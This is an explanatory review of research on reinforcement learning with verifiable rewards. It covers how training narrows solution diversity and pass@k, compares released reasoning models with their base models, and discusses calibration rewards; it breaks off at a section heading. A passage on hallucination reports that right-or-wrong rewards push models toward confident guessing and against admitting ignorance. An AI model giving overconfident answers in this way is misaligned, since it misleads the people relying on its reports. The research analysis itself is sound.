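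The researchers also picked out 28 families of methods that the model had used in at least 5% of its answers at step 50 and in none of 320 answers at step 275. When given the opening of an answer from one of these families, the step-275 model completed it 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model, so training had clearly suppressed these methods rather than erased them. The completion rate was only 8.7% for a broader set of 276 families that never appeared in free sampling, though many of these may have been rare from the start.

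The jump from 1.8% to 21.2% calls for some caution. The test prompt seems to have hurt the model in general, since without an opening it found a solution of any kind only 6% of the time, compared with its usual 28.5%. The effect also comes mostly from three-number puzzles, where little work remains after the first move. On 82 four-number puzzles, the completion rate was 4.9%, compared with 1.3% for random arithmetic. In the GRPO series, the opening raised completions in the chosen family from 10.4% to 18.8%, but valid solutions of any kind fell from 43.4% to 35.4%.

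Why would training turn a model away from an opening that it can finish? In Zhou and Li's simplified account, the push on opening b is

$$q_b\,(\mu_b-\bar\mu),$$

where q_b is how often the model starts with b, μ_b is how often it then succeeds, and μ̄ is its average success rate. Suppose a model opens with "4 ×" 70% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts, and opens with "9 −" 30% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those. Its average success rate is 44%. The push on "4 ×" is 0.7 × 0.06, or +0.042, and the push on "9 −" is −0.042. Every correct answer earns the same reward, yet "9 −" loses ground because the model botches it more often. As it becomes rarer, the model also gets fewer chances to practise it.

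### Bringing solutions back

If the model can still finish the methods it no longer starts, changing how its answers begin should recover some of those methods. Zhou and Li compared several ways of changing the opening at training step 275, using 64 answers to each of 100 puzzles. The unmodified model had coverage of 0.111 and a pass@1 of 0.278.

The most successful change to a single model replaced the weights in layers 20–28, near the end of the network, with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. Coverage rose 37% to 0.152, and pass@1 was 0.305, with no sign of a loss in accuracy. Prompting the model for a different valid method raised coverage only to 0.125, a gain that could be chance. Drawing half the answers from each checkpoint raised coverage to 0.211 but cut pass@1 to 0.161.

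Raising the temperature recovered some coverage in Zhou and Li's tests, although they conclude that surface changes such as prompts and temperature fail to recover variety. At a temperature of 2.0, with a filter against very unlikely tokens, coverage rose from 0.108 to 0.194 and pass@1 fell from 0.284 to 0.238. Coverage rose more than it did with the blended weights, though the two gains aren't strictly comparable because the temperature sweep used 320 answers per puzzle. Nothing they tried on the step-275 model brought coverage back to the 0.337 of step 50.

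They also tried dividing the answers evenly among the openings that the solver had identified as workable. For the same number of tokens, this raised coverage by 0.077 at step 275 but made no difference at step 50, when the model was still trying many openings by itself. The method is useful for checking the diagnosis but impractical as a remedy, because it requires a program that can already identify which openings lead to a solution.

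### Learning from several solutions per puzzle

Zhou and Li tested whether a model has to narrow when it learns to solve these puzzles. They took the model that the GRPO series started from and trained it by supervised fine-tuning on solutions generated by the solver. With up to four solutions per training puzzle, it reached a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 0.333, compared with 0.268 and 0.429 for the last GRPO checkpoint. Coverage kept rising with more solutions per puzzle, reaching 0.766 with up to eight.

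Zhou and Li take this as confirmation that narrowing comes specifically from reinforcement learning, but the evidence is weaker than that because none of the fine-tuned models matched the accuracy of the last GRPO checkpoint. The model that saw one solution per puzzle had a pass@1 of 0.120 and a coverage of 0.471, nearly the same as the GRPO model at step 25 (0.121 and 0.467). At equal accuracy, then, imitating one solution per puzzle kept no more variety than 25 steps of reinforcement learning. The advantage of fine-tuning came from showing the model several solutions per puzzle, which is information that a right-or-wrong checker doesn't provide.

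The four-solution model's variety also didn't last. When training continued with GRPO, the entropy of its responses averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Nobody can list all the correct methods for ordinary mathematics problems, so researchers usually count solved problems instead. They compare which problems a model solves at least once in 256 tries before and after training. The net change can look small even when the model starts solving many problems and stops solving many others.

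In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) report full results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They trained it on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| | GRPO | Flat-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before and after training | 57.7% | 61.2% |
| Solved only before (lost) | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Solved only after (gained) | 5.4% | 6.3% |
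| Never solved | 30.6% | 29.7% |

GRPO's net loss was only 0.9 points, but almost 12% of the problems changed status. Kim and colleagues propose Flat-GRPO as a remedy. At regular intervals, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that worsens the training score fastest, computes the update there, and applies that update to the original parameters. This favours parameter settings where small changes affect the score less. They use a first-order approximation to argue that the method also slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct answers.

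The tally is imprecise because three of the five benchmarks are AIME exams with only 30 problems each. A single AIME problem shifts the average by 0.67 points, not much less than GRPO's whole net loss. The average pass@256 was 64.8% for GRPO and 67.3% for Flat-GRPO, with margins of error of 3 points or more. The results are clearer on short programming problems, where GRPO raised pass@1 from 42.3% to 56.7% and lowered pass@256 from 91.5% to 85.6%, while Flat-GRPO ended at 54.5% pass@1 and 89.6% pass@256.

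In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) track when the gains and losses happen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same MATH problems for 20 epochs and, after each epoch, retested the test problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable, mostly early in training. A larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved, and these losses kept accumulating as training continued. Some of these changes must be luck, since 256 failures don't rule out a low success rate. But the early gains count against the claim that this kind of training can only change how often a model solves problems it could already solve.

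From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the share of training weight given to problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight grew from 16% to 64%.

Yuan and colleagues call an update overtraining if it works on a problem that has nothing more to contribute to the measure of interest. For pass@k, the benefit of raising a problem's success rate p is proportional to

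$$k\,(1-p)^{k-1},$$

which shrinks very quickly when k is large. If a model gets one answer in eight right, its pass@256 on that problem already falls short of 1 by only about 10⁻¹⁵. On this argument, any problem with even one success in its group is finished business as far as pass@256 is concerned, and further updates can only narrow the answers. That goes slightly too far, because one success in eight can be a fluke. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% produces one in about 4% of groups, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Their proposed weighting method allows for this uncertainty and still puts about 97% of the weight on problems with no successes.

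They tested the argument by training only on problems at a chosen level of success. Updates restricted to problems with no correct answers out of eight raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, and updates restricted to problems with more successes tended to lower it. This is a striking result, because a group with no correct answers has nothing to reinforce. The update can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. (Ordinary GRPO would skip such a group.)

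A developer can get much of the benefit by stopping training sooner. In a version of training that gives correct answers less weight, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4%, close to the base model's 78.5%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. The full weighting method reached 78.5% on pass@256 and 37.1% on pass@1.

### Problems the base model rarely solves

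*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), a workshop paper by a different Zhou from the Countdown study's, sorts problems by how often the base model solves them. According to the paper, the problems a model is at risk of losing the ability to solve during training are "boundary" problems, which the base model solves on about 0.2% to 10% of tries. It nearly always fails them on a single try but often solves them at least once in 256.

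A crude model shows how this can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Let w be the base model's success rate on a problem, and suppose that after training the model is always right if w is above some threshold and always wrong if it is below. Pass@k then rises by (1 − w)^k on problems above the threshold and falls by 1 − (1 − w)^k on problems below it. A problem with w = 30% that becomes always right gains 0.70 in pass@1 and almost nothing in pass@256, which was already close to 1. A problem with w = 1% that becomes always wrong loses only 0.01 in pass@1 but 0.92 in pass@256.

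The model might end up answering the second problem incorrectly because 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer to it. Those groups produce no update under GRPO, so they don't reinforce the wrong answers directly. Zhou suggests that training on other problems meanwhile changes the shared parameters, and that the rare correct answer can become too unlikely to appear if the model hasn't yet been rewarded for it often enough.

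Three GRPO runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH roughly fit this pattern. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. On boundary problems alone, pass@256 fell by 39 points. However, Zhou's counts are inconsistent. The paper reports an average of 654 boundary problems lost but only 201 lost among all problems, even though the second count should include the first. It is plausible that losses concentrate on boundary problems, but the 39-point drop needs independent confirmation.

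Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to the base model on any problem that the base model failed in all eight attempts, and trains normally on the rest. The resulting model reached a pass@1 of 29.0% and a pass@256 of 73.0%. Stopping training early also helped in a single comparison run. The model had the same pass@1 at step 300 as at step 1,000, but it had lost only 16 points on boundary problems instead of 39.

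### Why the size of the loss varies

The length of training explains some of the differences. In the Countdown PPO run, coverage fell from 0.152 to 0.111 over the last 125 steps, with no gain in accuracy. In the GRPO series, tested on a separate set of 300 puzzles with 64 answers each, pass@1 rose from 0.142 at step 25 to 0.321 at step 100, while coverage rose slightly, from 0.358 to 0.385. By step 450, pass@1 had risen further, to 0.516, but coverage had fallen to 0.258.

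The size of the loss also depends on how hard the test problems are. On MATH-500, a fairly easy benchmark, Yuan and colleagues' base model solved 96.2% of problems within 256 tries (pass@256), and GRPO lowered that by about three percentage points. On OlympiadBench, plain reinforcement learning without group averages cut pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%. The base model has few rare successes to lose on a benchmark where it solves nearly every problem easily or solves almost none.

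The studies also use different training data. Countdown is a single kind of puzzle, and a model can score well on it by habitually starting the same way. A mixed set of mathematics problems probably keeps more methods in use, because different problems need different methods. None of these studies varies the mix of problems while holding everything else fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

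Problem counts and method counts also measure different losses. On the 58 Countdown puzzles that stayed solvable, the model lost half its solutions while pass@64 rose from 0.960 to 0.971, so a pass@k curve would not show the loss. The small net changes on mathematics benchmarks are therefore compatible with a much larger loss of alternative methods, which those studies could not measure.

Most of these runs left out the KL penalty, which probably made the losses larger. In Zhou's single run with the penalty, the loss on boundary problems was 18 points, compared with 39 without it, and pass@1 was about a point lower. The models are also small (1 to 7 billion parameters), and nearly all come from the Qwen family. Apart from the one programming test, every task is mathematical and has a single answer that a program can check.

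The Countdown result about openings may not carry over to long reasoning. After the first move, a Countdown solution has only 6 to 10 tokens left. When Zhou and Li started the model at different depths in four-number puzzles, the later checkpoint's advantage in finishing was smaller when more of the solution remained. They also found less varied first calculations in released models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on longer problems, but there a model that begins with an unfamiliar calculation has hundreds of tokens left in which to make a mistake.

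## Released reasoning models compared with their starting models

The dispute over what RLVR adds began with reasoning models that other teams had trained. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared each one with its starting model, giving both up to 1,024 tries at each problem.

### Where the base model overtakes

The mathematical part covers four Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and one Llama base model with 8 billion. Other teams had trained these models with reinforcement learning and no supervised stage beforehand, so reinforcement learning accounts for all the differences between each base model and its trained version. The six benchmarks range from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American competition. Yue and colleagues drew 128 answers per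 problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the small ones, using the same prompt for the base and trained models.

With one try per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models. The base models caught up after tens to hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 tries. On AIME24, two of the strongest trained models led by nearly 30 points at first but still fell behind. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics problems with diagrams, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

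For one 7-billion-parameter pair, the paper lists which AIME24 problems each model solved at least once. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a similar list for about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model had solved, and solved one that the base model had not.

The results are less uniform in the runs that Yue and colleagues carried out themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms and tested it on held-out olympiad problems. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, three of them slightly above the base. On the easier MATH500, all six scored above the base. Pass@256 dropped clearly, to 63.9%, only when they trained with GRPO for three times as long. The base and shorter-run GRPO figures match those in Zhou's later workshop paper to the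 decimal, so the two papers may not be independent evidence. Yue and colleagues also found that a KL penalty with β = 0.001 made pass@128 much lower, whereas Plyusov and colleagues found that a penalty helped.

Yue and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that all the reasoning their trained models use was already present in the base models. They found that a base model gives high probability to answers its trained version wrote, but they checked this on only two problems, with 16 answers to each. Their conclusion also means little without a stated number of tries, because a base model gives every text some probability. Their comparison with distillation is more informative. A model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of tries, so a 7-billion-parameter network can learn to do more than its base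 version can.

### Thousands of tries per question

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted lost and gained questions the same way as Kim and colleagues but with far more tries. It used 4,096 or 8,192 tries for most of the mathematics comparisons, and from 1,024 to 16,384 for logic, code, science and factual questions.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
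|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL v2 lost 175 questions and gained 48, a difference far too large to be chance. Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 23 and gained 16, which could easily be chance. Even ProRL v2 could still solve 93% of the questions its starting model could solve.

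Most of ProRL's benefit came from questions that both models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-try accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model reached 100% when given 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one try and the starting model 4%. With 1,024 tries, the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to reasoning written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. This measure doesn't depend on which answers a model happens to produce when sampled. Compared with its starting model, ProRL assigned this reasoning a lower probability on problems that only the starting model had solved, and a higher probability on problems that only ProRL had solved. But ProRL also assigned it a lower probability on problems that neither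 model had solved, so part of the shift may be a general move away from how other models write.

In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same dataset in two ways, once with SFT and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO version scored 41% with one try and the SFT version scored 36%. With 256 tries, the DAPO version scored 55%, compared with 63% for the base model and 67% for the SFT version. As in the Countdown experiments, SFT had the advantage of written solutions to copy.

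### Varied wording, settled answers

Researchers often track token-level entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, as a sign of narrowing. Wu and colleagues compared it with answer-level entropy, which measures how much 32 final answers to the same question vary.

In ProRL, token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer-level entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. DAPO-Qwen-32B showed the same pattern, with token-level entropy rising from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer-level entropy falling from 1.61 to 0.61. This can happen because a model can vary its wording and intermediate steps and still reach the same answer nearly every time. In the AceReason and Skywork models, both kinds of entropy fell.

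So steady token-level entropy doesn't show that a model's answers are staying varied. The fall in answer-level entropy is probably good in these cases, because wrong and unfinished answers count as variety, and ProRL's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% on the same questions. Neither measure shows how many correct methods a model uses.

### The case for longer training

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, who developed the ProRL training recipe, argue that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow to discover anything new. In their view, a few hundred steps on mathematics alone mostly teach a model to repeat what already works, and new strategies appear only with longer training on varied tasks. ProRL adds a KL penalty, which discourages sudden changes to the policy, and periodically resets the reference model so that the penalty doesn't tie the policy permanently to its starting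 point. By Tu and colleagues' summary of the claim, the trained model finds solutions that sampling from the starting model doesn't reach, and it improves most on tasks where the starting model did badly.

The counts in *The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with ProRL, give this argument some support. ProRL v1 stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of tries on three puzzle tasks, including one version of graph colouring. Of the 48 questions that v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, where its starting model had more room to improve. These results are evidence against a strict ceiling. But v2 has 12 more gains than v1 and also 12 more losses, so v2 found new solutions but did not recover old ones overall.

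### Right answers from bad reasoning

Another objection is that the base model's correct answers after many attempts may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once. A base model that guesses more widely than its trained version would appear to have broader ability.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, using a smaller model to judge each piece of reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, which checks only the answer, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the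 trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024.

They also offer a reason to expect this. Let p be the share of the model's answers with sound reasoning, and let sound reasoning reach the right answer with probability a and flawed reasoning with probability b. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of an answer with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma},$$

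where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. This is positive whenever a is greater than b, so training favours sound reasoning even though the checker never looks at it. The result concerns sound reasoning as a whole and doesn't protect any particular sound method. Wen and colleagues add that a model's biases can sometimes make flawed reasoning pay. In their own training run, many correct answers to easy questions still contained flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

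The stricter measure makes less difference on other benchmarks. The trained model had only a slight advantage on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model also quickly found sound solutions, and it had no advantage on Minerva. The AIME result also depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge model, though Wen and colleagues manually checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about lucky guesses and read the solutions behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME24 the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, too few problems to support a conclusion. Programming gives better evidence, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, and the base model overtook the trained model there too. However, Wen and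 colleagues cite AceReason's developers, who report a lasting lead for their trained model on a newer programming benchmark. The objection also doesn't apply to the Countdown losses, because the answer in that puzzle is the whole calculation. Lucky guesses probably explain a good part of the crossover on competition mathematics, but they can't explain every loss.

### Scores that depend on the test conditions

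Tu and colleagues mainly criticize reported gains. They retested released models with one prompt family and one checker, averaging scores over 32 single tries. Open-RS3, a small reasoning model, scored 30.9% on AIME24, compared with a reported 46.7%, and STILL-3 scored 31.5% instead of 39.3%. Other results held up or improved, such as DAPO-Qwen-32B's 51.6% against a reported 50.0%. On benchmarks this small, changing only the random seed and sampling settings can move a score by three to five points. If the trained model got many tries and the base model got one, the measured gain from training would also include the benefit of extra sampling.

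Leaked test questions also complicate these comparisons. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem and asked them to continue. Without seeing the end of the question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025, which came out later. Tu and colleagues worry that remembered answers can be mistaken for gains in reasoning. Remembered answers can also inflate a base model's pass@k, in which case some of what training appears to lose was recall. Wen and colleagues found the trained model's clearest advantage on AIME 2025, which is consistent with this explanation. Most of the models in these comparisons come from the Qwen family, so new test problems matter to both sides of the dispute.

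### Twenty released models under a token limit

Even a fair single-try score mixes different kinds of improvement. One is finishing more answers, because every test limits the length of an answer and a model that runs out of tokens before reaching a conclusion gets no credit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint, separates this effect in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all of which started from models that had already learned to write long reasoning. Each model and its starting model answered every problem eight times under several token limits, on two sets of physics problems and two of mathematics.

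Let f be the share of answers a model finishes and a the share of finished answers that are right, with subscript 0 for the starting model and 1 for the trained one. Single-try accuracy is f × a, and its change splits exactly into

$$(f_1-f_0)\,a_1\;+\;f_0\,(a_1-a_0).$$

Yang calls the first term finishing and the second reliability. Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, so it scores 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, so it scores 54%. Of the 24-point gain, 18 points come from finishing and 6 from reliability.

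The third part, reach, is meant to capture new ability. Yang takes the problems that the starting model finished all eight times and got wrong every time, and adds up the trained model's score on them. A problem that the starting model solves 10% of the time would still land in this group 43% of the time, so Yang subtracts the reverse case, the starting model's score on problems the trained model got wrong in all eight tries. With n problems in total,

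$$\text{reach}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{q\in U_0}s_1(q)-\sum_{q\in U_1}s_0(q)\Big),$$

where U₀ and U₁ are the problems that the starting and trained models left unsolved and s is the single-try score. Finishing and reliability are then adjusted so that the three parts add up to the whole change.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the total change in scores, with gains and losses added together rather than offset. Much of this difference disappears when the starting models get more tokens. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

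The balance between gains from finishing and gains from reliability shifts when each model has the token limit it was trained with. In four of the 20 pairs, that limit still often cut off the starting model, and on physics these four gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. The other 16 gained 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability, which rose in all 16. A language model examined 28 problems that trained models got right more often and identified 26 steps that had decided the outcome. It found all 26 in the starting models' own attempts, often in answers where the model didn't carry them through.

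Reach averaged 0.3 percentage points on the main physics set and did not exceed 2.1 on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by sampling more answers or reading the existing ones. The starting model could solve many of them with more tries, and on others the two models' answers differed only in how they were written. After these checks, five physics problems still counted as newly solved, two of them by ProRL v2.

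ProRL v2 is also the main exception to the low figures for reach. If a starting model was never right but ran out of tokens in some of its eight tries, Yang counts the problem under finishing and reliability. Counting such problems as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, but would not raise it above 2 points for any of the other 15 pairs checked this way. It is unclear how much of the 6.7 points is new ability, because in the pairs with tight token limits, the starting models solved 44% of these problems when given 64,000 tokens.

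Yang also tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model new physics knowledge directly, using training that supplied the physical set-up of problems the model almost never solved. Four versions allowed a fair test, including ones with hints and a teacher's full solution, and none clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. But these runs lasted at most 60 updates, compared with 3,000 for ProRL v2.

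Eight tries are enough to analyse single-try gains but too few to detect most of the losses that Yue, Wu and their colleagues describe, because those involve much rarer successes. Yang's main physics set also leaves out problems that another 8-billion-parameter model never solved. This limits how much reach could appear there, but reach also stayed below 2 points on a harder, unfiltered set. The starting models had already improved a great deal by imitating stronger ones, so the results may not apply to a base model that has never been trained on long reasoning and has more left to learn from reinforcement learning.

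### Rare answers and rare situations

A "rare case" can mean a correct answer that the model seldom gives or a situation that seldom occurs in the world. Pass@k measures the first kind, where the model may answer an ordinary question correctly only once in several hundred tries. The headache that lifts whenever someone leaves the house is the second kind, and a model might recognise it every time. A fall in pass@256 on olympiad problems therefore doesn't show that a model has become worse with uncommon illnesses, unusual inputs or obscure facts.

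It doesn't show that they are safe either. If no training problem involves a leap year, the reward does nothing to preserve correct handling of 29 February, but training can make correct handling more common if the tests for a programming exercise include that date. Testing this would mean comparing single-try accuracy on a set of unusual situations before and after training.

Some existing results partly test how models handle unusual inputs and unfamiliar instructions. Yue and colleagues tested coding with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to older exercises to catch programs that fail on unusual inputs. But a pass rate for whole exercises doesn't show which inputs caused the failures. For instruction following, Tu and colleagues cite IFBench, a benchmark of 58 unfamiliar constraints on how to write an answer. Models tend to overfit to the few constraints they trained on, but RLVR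 improved how precisely they followed new ones.

*The Invisible Leash* includes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in its totals, but a model given a thousand tries at a question whose answer is a year could easily guess correctly by luck. Tu and colleagues instead compare accuracy on hard factual questions that all the models in a group attempted. DeepSeek-R1 answered 34.6% of them correctly, and DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, answered 27.5% correctly, so this comparison shows no general loss of factual knowledge.

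Among 14-billion-parameter models, accuracy was 12.5% for an ordinary assistant, 10.5% for a version that had learned reasoning by imitation, and 10.0% for one trained with reinforcement learning. The number of unanswered questions fell much more, from 1,136 for the assistant to 102 for the imitation-trained model and 103 for the one trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation alone produced nearly the same drop, so reinforcement learning can't be the only reason reasoning models so seldom decline to answer.

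## Training runs that measure confidence and admission of ignorance

Comparisons of released models don't show how much reinforcement learning itself reduces "I don't know" answers, because imitation training alone had nearly the same effect. Researchers can get a better estimate from training runs that differ only in the reward, by comparing each model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

### What a guess earns

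A right-or-wrong checker gives no credit for "I don't know", so any guess scores better on average. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that pretraining creates statistical pressure toward confident falsehoods, and that evaluations based on accuracy then reward unwarranted guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same line of work, adds that no model can reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer, but a model can abstain when uncertain.

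A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. The best strategy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.4 and the model should abstain. At t = 0.2, a wrong answer loses only 0.25, so the same guess averages about +0.13 and the model should answer.

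Under GRPO with a plain right-or-wrong reward, an "I don't know" loses probability only when another answer in the same group is correct. If a group of eight replies contains four abstentions and four guesses, each with a 30% chance of being right, at least one guess is right 76% of the time. The update then lowers the probability of the abstentions just as it does for the wrong guesses. If a question has no answer, all eight replies score zero and the update does nothing. So when training makes a model answer unanswerable questions, the habit must have carried over from answerable ones.

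### Calibration error and the Brier score

To measure expected calibration error, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

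The three can disagree badly. The table shows what they give for a hypothetical model that gets 30% of its answers right.

| What the model states | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 30% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 60% when right, 50% when wrong | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The third model has a large calibration error, but its confidence perfectly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error also falls when an overconfident model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence stays the same, which matters for interpreting the results below.

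An early warning came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. After post-training the match was much worse. That comparison covers all of post-training, and it concerns token probabilities, whereas most later studies ask the model to state a number. (Researchers can also infer confidence from how much repeated answers to a question disagree.)

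### A reward for stating the right number

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward simplifies to

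$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, stating 30% confidence earns an average reward of 0.09, stating 0% earns nothing, and stating 100% earns −0.4. In general, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the best policy states its true chance of success. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the best policy also gives the answer most likely to be right.

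This reward still doesn't favour abstaining. "I don't know" counts as wrong and earns at most 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns 0.0025 on average. A model trained this way should learn to state accurately how likely its guesses are to be right, which is a different skill from withholding them.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so some questions lacked enough evidence to answer. They trained one copy with the RLCR reward and another with the usual reward for correctness, then tested both on HotpotQA and six other datasets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

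| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training left the model with a calibration error equal to its error rate, at 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on other tasks, and an AUROC of exactly 0.50. A model that assigned about 100% confidence to every answer would produce these figures. Calibration error still fell on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose.

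The loss from ordinary reinforcement learning is smaller than the phrase "hurts calibration" in the paper's summary may suggest. The base model's AUROC was only 0.54, so its stated confidence was already close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR mostly taught the model something it had not been doing before. The same pattern appeared when Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.26 with the correctness reward and to 0.10 with RLCR, at nearly identical accuracy. On five other tasks, the correctness reward raised calibration error from 0.45 to 0.49, while RLCR lowered it to 0.25.

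One weakness of the comparison is that only the RLCR model was trained to state its confidence. To get a confidence figure from the other model, the researchers appended a sentence beginning "Thinking time ended" and let the model complete it. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty first slightly lowered its calibration error, from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere. The RLCR model's errors without that analysis were 0.09 and 0.26, so the reward reduced calibration error more than the prompt did.

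On HotpotQA, the correctness-trained model also kept some usable information about which of its answers to doubt, although its stated confidence didn't reveal it. When Damani and colleagues used the average probability of the tokens in its answers as a confidence score, the AUROC was 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. They describe this baseline as poor because the probabilities are far too high, and the calibration error was indeed 0.36, but the scores were still good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

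### Whether honest confidence costs accuracy

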